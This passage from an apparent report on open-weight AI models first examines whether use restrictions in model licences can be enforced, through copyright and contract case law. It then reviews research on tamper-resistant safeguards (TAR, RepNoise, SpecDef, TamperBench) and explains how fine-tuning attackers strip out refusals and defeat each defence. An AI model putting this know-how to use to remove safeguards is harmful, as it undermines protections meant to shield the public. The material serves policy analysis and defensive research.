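Cost alone doesn't explain the lack of lawsuits either. Henderson and Lemley point out that some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world, and that lawyers might take the worst cases for free. The problem is that, as Mitchell observes, a lawsuit can only recover what the violator has, which might be little more than a promise to stop. This makes suing pointless for a university lab or a small company. Large developers also risk weakening their other licences. The threat of a lawsuit still worries some people while no court has examined it, but if a court ruled that weights had no copyright protection, people would stop worrying about the licences of every model the developer had released.

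Motive probably matters most. Developers usually publish weights because they want other people to build on them, and a company that sues its users will drive some of them to a competitor with an MIT licence. Use restrictions can also benefit a developer that never enforces them. When the US government asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta cited the Llama 2 use policy as one of its precautions. Mitchell suspects that some developers mainly want relief from the thought that their work helps people do harm, and a licence can provide that relief as soon as the model is released.

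Developers seem to write terms more precisely when they can enforce them and would gain from doing so. Moonshot specified its revenue thresholds to the dollar, and they apply to companies that are easy to find and can afford to pay. The usual restrictions on disinformation are vaguer. They apply to people who are often anonymous and poor, and the harm from breaking them falls on somebody other than the developer.

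### Do the terms deter anyone?

Contractor and colleagues make a good case that a licence restriction can work for years without a single lawsuit. Large organisations have lawyers review the licence of any software before staff can use it. If the licence forbids the planned use, the lawyers will usually tell the organisation to find another model, and the developer never hears about it. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can deter people who read licences and have something to lose.

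There is some evidence that licence terms deter people. Users complained about NVIDIA's guardrail clause, which they would not have done if they had been planning to ignore it. According to the post on the change, the old terms had made the model unattractive for many purposes, which suggests that some people avoided it because of them. Heretic's reported removal of its Llama models is also consistent with deterrence. But nobody has measured how many harmful uses these licences prevent, and it would be hard to do because companies rarely announce that they have decided against a use.

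Licences also tend not to deter the people most likely to do harm. A hospital's lawyers might read the ban on medical advice in OpenRAIL-M and cancel a project that doctors would have supervised, while someone selling fake cures online uses the same model without reading the licence. Deterrence works better when a reputable company is tempted to do something harmful, such as screening job applicants with a model that nobody has tested for bias. A clear restriction gives the company's lawyers and engineers a reason to object, and they are much better placed than the developer to know what the company is doing.

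## Would a court enforce the terms, and against whom?

No developer has yet sued over the use restrictions in a model licence, so lawyers who warn a company against breaking one are guessing what a court would do. In the invented case, A could claim that B or C infringed its copyright, or that B broke a contract. Copyright is the better way to enforce a limit on fine-tuning, because it covers changes to a work, while contract is better for enforcing a ban on disinformation. But A probably has no copyright in the weights, and its contract doesn't bind C.

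### Conditions and covenants

A copyright licence gives someone permission to do things that would otherwise infringe, such as copying a program. Some of its terms are conditions, which limit the permission, so a person who breaks one is copying without permission. Others are covenants, which are promises that the copyright owner can enforce only under contract law.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 Federal Circuit case, was about free software for programming the chips in model trains. Robert Jacobsen managed the software project. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that included some of the project's files without the authors' names, copyright notices or description of changes that the licence required. The trial judge thought Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract, and refused to order Katzer to stop. The appeal judges disagreed because the licence let people change and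 share the files "provided that" they followed its rules, and under California law those words usually create a condition.

The difference between a copyright claim and a contract claim mattered because Jacobsen charged nothing for his software. Both sides accepted at the hearing that there might be no way to calculate his losses under a contract claim. In a copyright case, a judge can order the infringer to stop, and US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work without proof of the owner's actual loss. A developer that gives its weights away would want these remedies for the same reason.

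But a developer can't turn every term into a condition by writing "provided that" in front of it. The Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010) concerned Glider, a program MDY sold that played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft while the user was away. Blizzard, which made the game, banned such programs in its terms of use. Playing the game copies it into the computer's memory, so Blizzard argued that players who used Glider were copying the game without permission.

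The judges held that the ban was a covenant, or promise, because nothing in the terms made the licence depend on obeying it and courts prefer to read an unclear term as a promise. They also held that breaking a licence infringes copyright only if the conduct involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work. They borrowed an example from another case, in which a licence lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe the copyright, but reading to the end would only break a promise. Without this limit, the judges said, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement.

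This makes use restrictions harder to enforce through copyright. C's computer copies the weights into memory whenever C runs the model, as a player's computer does with World of Warcraft. But copyright gives A no exclusive right over lying to the public, so a ban on disinformation would probably be a covenant however A worded it. A requirement to keep the model's refusals, however, limits adaptation, and the duty to attach the licence to a shared copy limits distribution, much like the terms in Jacobsen's case. If A drafted these two terms as conditions, B could infringe copyright by breaking them.

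All of this assumes A has a copyright. Jacobsen had registered his, and nobody disputed it. A US developer normally has to apply for registration and wait for an answer before it can sue, so the Copyright Office would probably consider who wrote the weights before any judge did. If nobody owns the weights, B can copy and change them without A's permission, so A gains nothing by limiting it. As Henderson and Lemley explain, open-source licences work because the owner can threaten to withdraw the right to use the material. NVIDIA made this threat in its old guardrail clause, but it would have meant little to someone who didn't need NVIDIA's permission.

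A developer with a valid copyright could still become unable to enforce it if its licence restricts users too much. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company's standard licence barred customers from developing a competing product for 99 years. The appeal court called this copyright misuse, which prevents an owner from enforcing its copyright for as long as the misuse continues. A developer that forbids its users to build rival models might therefore put the safety terms in the same licence at risk.

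### Agreeing to a licence by downloading a model

A contract can restrict the use of material that nobody owns, as ProCD's did with its phone listings, but the party enforcing it has to show that the other party agreed to it. Most US courts require only a conspicuous link to the terms, and then treat someone who keeps using the site as having accepted them. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the licence, which easily meets this standard.

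The evidence is much weaker if the licence is just another file in the download, because B may never have opened it. People also download copies that others have uploaded without the licence, and Henderson and Lemley found a website offering Stable Diffusion with no terms anywhere on the page. In January 2024 a California judge rejected a claim by Meta against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, because Meta's terms didn't cover gathering public information from Facebook and Instagram without logging in. Someone who downloads a model without an account and never sees any terms could make a similar argument.

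A developer can make a court more likely to enforce its terms by requiring users to create an account and click to accept the terms before every download. The account also helps the developer identify whom to sue, though the user may have given a false name. But these requirements make the model less convenient to download than a rival without them, and they don't apply to people who get copies from other sites.

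### When copyright law blocks a contract claim

Federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts," state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law in the US is state law. Preemption exists partly because Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to copy, and companies could otherwise undo that decision by forbidding copying in their terms of use.

Preemption can apply to material that copyright doesn't protect, so A can't necessarily avoid it by conceding that nobody owns the weights. A court will usually ask whether A's claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Federal appeals courts disagree about what counts as an extra element.

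In *ProCD*, the Seventh Circuit held that the agreement itself was enough to avoid preemption, because a contract between two parties is not equivalent to a right against everyone. Several other circuits have followed this view, under which nearly any licence term is safe from this form of preemption.

The Second Circuit took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying its transcriptions through another company and showing them in search results, contrary to Genius's terms of service. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of contract. The judges dismissed the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs.

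A different objection succeeded in X Corp.'s case against Bright Data, which had collected and sold public posts from the social network X. Judge William Alsup dismissed the claims in May 2024 because he thought enforcing X's terms would frustrate the aims of copyright law, a conflict known as conflict preemption. Enforcement would have let X decide who could copy posts it didn't own, deprived Bright Data of the defence of fair use, and restricted access to facts that Congress had left free. Guy Rub, a legal scholar, welcomed the decision in a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*. Rub called conflict preemption the right question, and noted that it also avoided many Ninth Circuit rulings that had rejected the other kind of preemption in contract cases.

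X then filed a new complaint. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (N.D. Cal., 26 November 2024), Alsup still refused to let X sue over copying and selling the data, but he allowed its claims about access to go ahead. X now alleged that Bright Data had used fake accounts and disguised its identity to get around limits on the site, and that scrapers had forced X to spend more than $100 million a year on extra servers. Similar allegations could help a company that hosts its own model, but they are little use to A, because B runs the weights on its own machine and puts no strain on A's servers.

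No appeal court appears to have ruled on preemption in X's case, and another judge in the same district has since been more favourable to contracts. Reddit sued Anthropic for allegedly collecting its users' posts without permission to train the chatbot Claude. In March 2026 the judge held that copyright law didn't preempt Reddit's claims, which included breach of contract, and returned the case to a state court, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says the ruling relied largely on Reddit's user agreement and technical safeguards. In August the two companies debated preemption again, for nearly two hours, before a San Francisco judge, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

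AI companies have mixed interests in these cases. They want to train on other people's websites, but many forbid customers to train rival models on their chatbots' answers. If Anthropic persuades the courts that preemption defeats Reddit's terms, someone who copies Claude's answers could use the same argument against Anthropic.

### Why use restrictions may survive

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be the first terms to fail. A developer that forbids people to train a rival on its model's answers is, much like Genius, trying to control the copying of text it doesn't own. The ban also denies competitors the fair use defence that developers rely on for their own training. Antitrust law is another obstacle. A company can usually refuse to deal with someone, but courts are more suspicious if it deals only with people who promise not to compete. In April 2025, for example, Alsup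 let Bright Data pursue most of its counterclaims that X's terms created an illegal monopoly over public data, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025).

A ban on disinformation or fraud has a better chance in court because it concerns what someone does to other people. Henderson and Lemley compare it with a case in which the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch put a photograph of surfers in its catalogue, named them, and sold shirts like the ones they were wearing. Copyright law didn't preempt the surfers' claims, because they objected to the use of their identities to sell clothes and not just to the copying of a photograph. A could similarly argue that it objects to C deceiving people, whether or not C copies anything.

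A term's purpose matters more than its label. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once told users that it would seek money from them if they infringed someone else's intellectual property and this cost the company money. Enforcing that term would let Midjourney sue over the infringement of other people's rights, even though the term looks like a rule about responsible use.

A developer's conduct also has to match its stated reasons for restricting use. X told Alsup that it was protecting its users' privacy and keeping data away from bad people. He replied that X was "happy to allow the extraction and copying" as long as it got paid. A developer would invite the same response if it forbade a dangerous use in its public licence but sold permission to anyone who asked.

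Limits on fine-tuning are harder to defend than limits on use, because copyright covers adapting a work. The closest precedents concern bans on reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works), and the courts have split. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit held that federal law preempted a Louisiana statute that allowed such bans. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced such a ban. A could improve its chances by tying the limit to a purpose, for instance by banning the removal of refusals when the aim is to help with fraud. But A would then have to prove B's purpose, which is much harder than showing that the refusals are gone.

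A duty to do something when sharing a model may also be enforceable. *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (Meeker, 2024) describes a lawsuit by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, against the television maker Vizio. The Conservancy wanted Vizio to release source code as the GPL requires, and sued only for breach of contract. Vizio tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law governed it, but failed, and as of May 2024 the case was awaiting trial in state court. The Conservancy hadn't written the software. If people other than the author can enforce a licence, someone harassed with a model might eventually be able to enforce the model's use restrictions too.

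The Conservancy also asked the court to order the code's release rather than award money. This avoids one of the main weaknesses of a contract claim, which is that a company in California can't win damages for a breach that did it no harm.

According to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*, X's first complaint failed partly because it hadn't alleged any damage from unauthorised access. A would also have trouble showing damage. It gives the model away, so it loses no sale when B removes the refusals, and most of the harm from disinformation falls on the people who believe it. A might point to news stories that blame its model, but it would struggle to put a figure on the damage. Moonshot could more easily show damage against a hosting company that avoided its revenue terms, because it could claim the fee the company should have negotiated.

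### Can the terms reach C?

C never agreed to anything, so A can't sue C for breach of contract. A might be able to sue some outsiders for interfering with its contract with B. In California, A would have to show that the outsider knew about the contract and intentionally induced B to break it, causing A a loss. Blizzard brought a similar claim under Arizona law against MDY for selling Glider to Blizzard's players, and the Ninth Circuit sent the claim back for trial. A could try this against someone who paid B to strip out the refusals. But C only found the model after B had uploaded it, so C didn't induce B to do anything.

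A might prefer a restriction that bound whoever had the file. Companies have tried this with ordinary goods for more than a century. The publisher of a novel, *The Castaway*, printed a notice in each copy saying that any sale below a dollar would infringe its copyright. Macy's sold the book for 89 cents. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that copyright did not let the publisher control the price of copies it had already sold, and Macy's had made no contract about the price.

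This principle is called exhaustion, because selling a copy uses up the owner's right to control that copy. Patent law has a similar rule. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Impression Products bought the empty cartridges and refilled them. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that Lexmark couldn't sue Impression for infringing its patents. Lexmark might have had a contract claim against the original customers, but not against Impression, which had promised it nothing. C is in much the same position as Impression.

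Software companies try to avoid exhaustion by saying they license each copy instead of selling it. The Ninth Circuit accepts this if the owner calls the transaction a licence, significantly restricts transfers and imposes notable limits on use. The World of Warcraft licence met that test. Players could pass on the game only if they deleted their own copies and the new player accepted the terms. Open-weight licences, by contrast, generally invite people to share the model, so someone who downloads a model might own that copy even if the document is called a licence.

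Exhaustion wouldn't give B much freedom if A did have a copyright. It lets an owner sell a second-hand disc, but B keeps the original file and creates a new copy with every upload and download. In 2018 the Second Circuit refused to apply exhaustion to a website for reselling digital music, because each transfer made a new copy. The EU's Court of Justice was more generous in *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), which allowed people to resell downloaded software they had paid for, but only if they made their own copy unusable.

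If A has no copyright, there is no right to exhaust, and A's claim fails simply because C has no contract with A. Henderson and Lemley observe that when courts have enforced software terms against later users, the terms have usually come with the product and appeared on the new user's screen. Weights can't display anything by themselves. A could supply a program that shows the licence before it loads the model, but C can load the weights with different software.

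### Is removing a guardrail a kind of hacking?

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Blizzard had built a program called Warden to detect Glider and disconnect anyone using it, and MDY changed Glider to avoid detection. The appeals court upheld MDY's liability under the Act for helping players get around a control on access to the live game.

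Warden worked because players had to connect to Blizzard's servers. The trial judge found that Warden didn't control access to the game's code on players' own computers, since they could read that code without connecting. Downloaded weights are more like that code, because B already has the whole model, including the parts that A trained it not to use. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption so that they could test models without legal risk. In 2024 the Office concluded that they didn't need one, because bypassing a model's guardrails, or fine-tuning it in ways that avoid them, isn't circumvention.

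The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is no more useful to A. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to search for work. The Supreme Court held that misusing information he was entitled to see did not violate the act. B is likewise entitled to see all of the weights. The act would apply to someone who broke into A's servers to steal unreleased weights, but not to someone else merely for downloading them later and ignoring A's terms.

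### Contracts and open-source licences in Europe

EU law is more favorable to contracts over unprotected material. PR Aviation, a Dutch price-comparison site, took flight information from Ryanair's website. Visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited automated collection of the data for commercial purposes. The EU's Database Directive limits what the owner of a protected database can forbid by contract, so PR Aviation argued that Ryanair's terms were invalid. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that those limits don't apply to a database the directive doesn't protect, so Ryanair could restrict the use of its data by contract, subject to national law.

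Oddly, a company can impose stricter terms on a database when it has no special right in it than when it does. This would help A, because if weights aren't a protected database, the directive doesn't prevent A from forbidding B to fine-tune them, whereas a US court might find such a term preempted. A would still have to prove that B accepted the terms, and national rules on unfair terms and competition might limit them. *Ryanair* also doesn't create a contract between A and C.

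European courts have also enforced open-source licences through copyright. Entr'Ouvert, a French software cooperative, published Lasso, a program that handles online logins, under the GPL. The telecoms company Orange used it in a system for a French government website without following the licence. Entr'Ouvert sued in 2011. The lower courts held that it could claim only for breach of contract, but the Cour de cassation overturned that in 2022. In February 2024 the Paris appeal court ordered Orange to pay damages that included €500,000 for lost income.

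Entr'Ouvert's case against Orange took almost 13 years, even though Orange was easy to identify and able to pay. Entr'Ouvert also had a copyright in code that its programmers had written. A developer would need to establish that it has a copyright in its weights before it could rely on the ruling.

### A's claims against B and C

Suppose A's licence forbids disinformation and, unlike the original example, also requires people to keep the model's refusals. B removes the refusals and uploads the model without the licence, and C uses it for fake news. The table shows A's likely legal position in the US.

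| Term | Claim | Defendant | Main obstacle | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disinformation | Copyright | C | A probably has no copyright, which wouldn't cover disinformation anyway | Probably none |
| No disinformation | Contract | B | B only failed to pass on the ban, and A has to prove a loss | Damages, or perhaps an order to add the licence |
| No disinformation | Contract | C | C never agreed to the ban | None |
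| Keep the refusals | Copyright | B | A probably has no copyright | Damages and an order to remove the upload |
| Keep the refusals | Copyright | C | A probably has no copyright | Damages and an order to stop copying the model |
| Keep the refusals | Contract | B | Preemption, and proof of a loss | Damages, or perhaps an order to remove the upload |
| Keep the refusals | Contract | C | C never agreed to keep them | None |

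If weights did have copyright protection, the rule about refusals would help A more against C than the ban on disinformation would. B's version would be an unauthorised adaptation, so C could infringe by copying it, even without knowing where it came from. A wouldn't need to prove what C did with the model. But a student who downloaded B's version to write poems could infringe in the same way, which is a reason to be wary of giving developers this power.

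If A has no copyright claim, its most realistic claim is against B for breach of contract. That claim is worth bringing only if B is a company that clicked to accept the licence and earns money from the altered model.

### A licence with one customer

A negotiated licence solves several of these problems. If A supplies its model to a bank under a signed contract instead of publishing it, the bank can't plausibly say that it never saw the terms. Preemption is also less of a threat. When Alsup dismissed X's claims, he said he wasn't concerned with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A promise to pay helps too, since even courts that take a strict view of preemption tend to enforce such promises.

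The contract can also help A detect breaches. A could require the bank to keep records of who uses the model and of every fine-tuned version, and to let an auditor inspect the records once a year. The auditor might miss a deliberate fraud, but would have a good chance of noticing that a department had removed the model's refusals. A public licence could contain the same clause, but A would have no practical way to audit thousands of strangers.

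Damages are also easier, because the parties can agree in advance on a sum that the bank will pay for a particular breach, such as sharing the weights. US courts generally enforce these clauses if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to measure, but not if it is simply a punishment. A would no longer have to show exactly what a leaked model had cost it. The contract could also require the bank to delete the weights when the licence ends, though A would have to trust the bank to do so unless the auditor could check.

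A powerful customer can negotiate these terms away. A bank, for example, may refuse to let outsiders inspect its systems or insist on a low cap on the damages it could owe. Moonshot has compromised by making separate agreements with large hosts of Kimi K3, which lets it negotiate with the few companies that serve the most users without needing a separate contract with everyone else.

Even a well-drafted agreement mainly gives A a claim against its own customer. If a bank employee posts the weights online, A can demand the agreed sum from the bank, but its only claim against the people who download them is whatever trade-secret claim survives the leak.

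## Can a finished model be made hard to fine-tune for harm?

A would have less need of a legal claim if B couldn't remove the model's refusals, but nobody knows how to make removing them impossible. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Tse and colleagues describe the aim as making the effort of removing a safeguard closer to that of retraining the model than to that of a few fine-tuning steps.

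### What a good defence has to do

Researchers usually measure the attacker's effort in training steps. In each step, the training software runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once. The learning rate determines how large the adjustment is. Raising the rate usually reduces the number of steps needed, but too high a rate ruins the model. The attacker chooses the rate, so a defence has to work at every rate an attacker might reasonably try.

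Making fine-tuning difficult isn't enough, because a developer could do that by replacing the weights with random numbers. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, use four conditions to define a good defence:

- **Resistance:** harmful fine-tuning takes more steps than the attacker can afford.
- **Stability:** the model does its ordinary work about as well as before.
- **Generalization:** the defence also works against harmful examples that the developer didn't use to build it.
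- **Trainability:** people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes about as easily as before.

They call a model that meets all four "immunized".

These defences are not meant to stop an attacker with an enormous budget, who could train a new model without safeguards. But fine-tuning away a model's refusals can take a few minutes, so there is still a lot of room to make it harder.

### TAR: practising against an attacker

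*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusals, and repeatedly simulates an attack on it. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful material, measures how dangerous the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would produce a safer copy. To try to stop attackers from recovering dangerous knowledge, the researchers ran 750 rounds, with simulated attacks of 64 steps.

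Each adjustment makes the following sum as small as possible:

*a* × (danger after the simulated attack) + *b* × (damage to ordinary abilities)

The developer chooses *a* and *b* to decide how much usefulness to give up for resistance. How the researchers measured danger also mattered. When they maximised the attacker's error, the simulated attack failed for a few steps and then recovered. Making the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better, and eventually held the attack back for all of its steps.

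TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, using the WMDP benchmark. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which test expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything directly dangerous. Guessing would score 25%. On the biology questions, the undefended model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model's score rose to an average of only 35.2%, while the best of the other defences averaged 61.3%.

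Adding this resistance lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals, which are what A wants to preserve. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful test requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Even before any attack, TAR had lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The model was also less resistant to some kinds of fine-tuning that weren't used in its training. Tamirisa and colleagues thought that future work could easily fix this.

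### RepNoise: scrambling what the model has learned

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a representation. Refusal training changes the model's answer, but it seems to leave most of the representations behind a harmful answer intact. This may be why a short fine-tune brings the harmful answers back.

Representation Noising, or RepNoise, tries to destroy those representations before release. The developer trains the model to get worse at predicting harmful answers, to stay good at predicting harmless ones, and to make its representations of harmful text close to random noise. According to a survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the developer applies this layer by layer so that the suppression reaches the model's full depth. That depth appears to be essential, because the defence failed completely when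 Rosati and colleagues left the earliest layers unchanged. Leaving the last third or so unchanged made little difference.

RepNoise worked well in its first tests. Fine-tuning an undefended Llama 2 chat model on 10,000 harmful examples raised its harmfulness score from 0.05 to about 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1. With RepNoise, the score never rose above 0.13. The model did almost as well as before on standard benchmarks and could still learn five harmless writing tasks. RepNoise also worked against types of harm that the researchers had left out when building the defence.

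However, those types came from the same collection of harmful questions. Attackers could break the defence by using a different collection, or by using more data and a higher learning rate. This is a serious weakness because a developer can't know which examples B will use.

The theory behind RepNoise also has a problem. It assumes that if a model no longer contains information about a harmful task, an attacker can only reteach the task slowly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical counterexample in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. The model's representations contain no information about the task, yet it relearns the task in a single training step. How fast a model learns depends on how its output responds to small changes in the weights, and removing information doesn't control that. They make the same argument about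 filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

### SpecDef: making the training itself fail

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Their method, Spectral Deformation (SpecDef), tries to make any further training unworkable while leaving the model's knowledge intact.

Fine-tuning reduces the model's error on the attacker's examples in a series of steps, each based only on the slope of the error at the current point. Large steps are safe where the slope changes gradually. Where it changes quickly, a large step can overshoot the low point and increase the error. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, and *L* is its upper limit. A standard choice of learning rate, which scales the steps, is 1/*L*, so higher curvature forces the attacker to take smaller steps.

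Rosati and colleagues use a standard result about how many steps this kind of training needs:

*k* ≥ *L*² × *D*² / *ε*²

Here *k* is the number of steps, *D* is the distance from the released weights to the weights where the attacker's training would settle, and *ε* sets how flat the loss surface must be before training counts as finished. Because the curvature *L* is squared, making it ten times larger would raise a bound of 50 steps to 5,000.

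A developer could also try to increase the distance *D*, but a trained model usually starts close to whatever people want to fine-tune it for, and earlier attempts to move it further away failed. Another idea is to put the model at a point where every small step increases the error. Such points are rare in large networks, hard to find, and possible to escape. The remaining option is to change the curvature.

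A developer can't use the formula to promise that an attack will take a certain time. The formula gives enough steps to guarantee the result in bad conditions, and a real attack may need fewer. If the loss surface is a simple bowl, the number of steps the best general method needs grows only with the square root of the curvature, *L*, so doubling the curvature adds about 41% more steps.

SpecDef raises *L* by changing a few of the model's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of numbers, which stretches the input more in some directions than in others. SpecDef multiplies the strongest stretches by a huge factor and adds another layer that shrinks the result by the same factor. This is like turning a microphone up ten-thousandfold and the loudspeaker down by the same amount, so that the music sounds the same but a slight turn of the loudspeaker's dial is deafening. Similarly, the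 model's answers stay the same, but small changes to its weights can now have a very large effect on them.

The change took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of the smaller gpt-oss model. In tests on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, even a factor of a billion moved benchmark scores by no more than about one point. With a factor of 10,000, attempts to teach that model dangerous biology ruined it within about a dozen steps at every learning rate tested. The researchers count this as a success because a ruined model is no use to an attacker. They also tried SpecDef on a version of Stable Diffusion trained to avoid nudity. After fine-tuning, the unprotected version produced nudity in about 119 of 205 images, and the protected version produced it in none.

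But SpecDef fails the trainability condition because it blocks harmless fine-tuning too. A hospital could run the model but couldn't fine-tune it on its own medical notes. This restriction is close to a technical version of a "no derivatives" licence. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might slow only harmful training, but they haven't built one.

### How long did the earlier defences last?

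Rosati and colleagues also compared ten earlier defences using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each defended model on dangerous biology and counted the steps until it answered 60% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, stopping at 510 steps if it never did. The table shows some of the results, including those for ELM and RMU, two methods that try to make a model forget a subject.

| Defence | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at the second-highest rate | Steps at the highest rate |
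|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | Not reached in 510 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not reached in 510 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 66 | 66 |

At the two highest rates, most of the defences lost their effect within about 20 to 70 steps. The exception, a model whose developers had filtered its training data, lasted about 126 steps at the highest rate.

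The result at the lowest learning rate shows why a defence can look much better in the paper that introduces it. TAR held out for hundreds of steps at that rate, as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported for their own tests, but an attacker has no reason to keep using a rate that doesn't work. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers find that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that estimate.

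Several hundred steps is not much of an obstacle. Even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. At the highest learning rate in the table, TAR made the attack more than six times longer, but the attack would still cost very little.

The attacker also needs harmful examples to train on, and these could be harder to obtain than computing time. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. It probably depends on the subject. Anyone can collect disinformation from the internet, but reliable instructions for making a weapon should be much harder to find.

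### A limit on slowing the attacker down

Raising the curvature can make training slower, but Rosati and colleagues proved that a developer can't keep raising it until fine-tuning takes as much compute as retraining if the attacker understands the defence.

Suppose *M* is the largest stretching factor in any layer of the defended model. They prove that the attacker can reduce it to the *k*-th root of *M* by making the model about *k* times as large. If *M* is a million, doubling the model's size reduces it to 1,000, and tripling reduces it to 100. The compute the attacker needs therefore grows in proportion to the model's size, while the resistance falls much faster.

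The theorem covers more than SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues show that, under common assumptions about how networks behave, changing the layers' weights is the only way to raise the curvature without limit. Any defence that relies on raising the curvature this way is open to the same kind of attack. The theorem might not apply to a defence that works differently, but that defence would still need evidence that it could withstand a skilled attacker.

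Developers can't get around this by choosing a larger factor. When the researchers altered one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, raising the factor from 100,000 to a billion increased *k* only from 2 to 4.

The researchers also tested the attack on SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million weights, with every layer defended. Without SpecDef, the model's refusals disappeared within 10 training steps. With a factor of 100,000 in every layer, the attacker had to make the defended model about four times as large. With a factor of 10 million, the attacker had to make it about ten times as large, which raised the memory needed from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, still manageable on a good gaming computer.

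The increase in size would be a more serious problem for a large model. If the tenfold increase also applied to gpt-oss-120b, its weights would take up about 600 gibibytes, far more than a hobbyist's computer can hold. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers haven't tested a fully defended model anywhere near that size. A company or a government could rent the necessary machines. The researchers themselves conclude that a large training bill would deter only attackers with little skill or money.

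### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

Defences are hard to compare when every paper uses different attacks and measures of harm. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common set of tests and applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. The tests covered nine kinds of tampering, ranging from fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberate attempts to remove refusals.

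For each combination of model and attack, the software tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It rejected any result in which the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by more than 10%, because careless fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help. Without this rule, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful scored 18% on the general test, down from 59%.

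All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. Those with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no safer. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93 in a smaller set of tests.

TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the largest reduction among the five defended models. But the TAR model scored about 18% on the general test even before the attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Most of this drop came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers that weren't in the requested format. A developer would give up much of the model's usefulness for a small gain in safety.

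Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. TAR lowered the average score after deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Four of the defences, including Booster, made almost no difference to the two models trained to follow instructions. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities and still left most of the harmful behaviour.

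The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. Booster lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned its settings for this attack. Neither of the two defences tuned this way did much against the full-strength attack, which still produced scores of at least 0.82.

TamperBench mainly tested refusals, so its results don't show how hard it is to teach a model a new subject. It also measures how helpful an answer looks, not whether someone could use it to commit a crime. But refusals are A's main safeguard in the invented case, and no defence tested so far would reliably stop B from removing them.

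### The November 2026 immunization study

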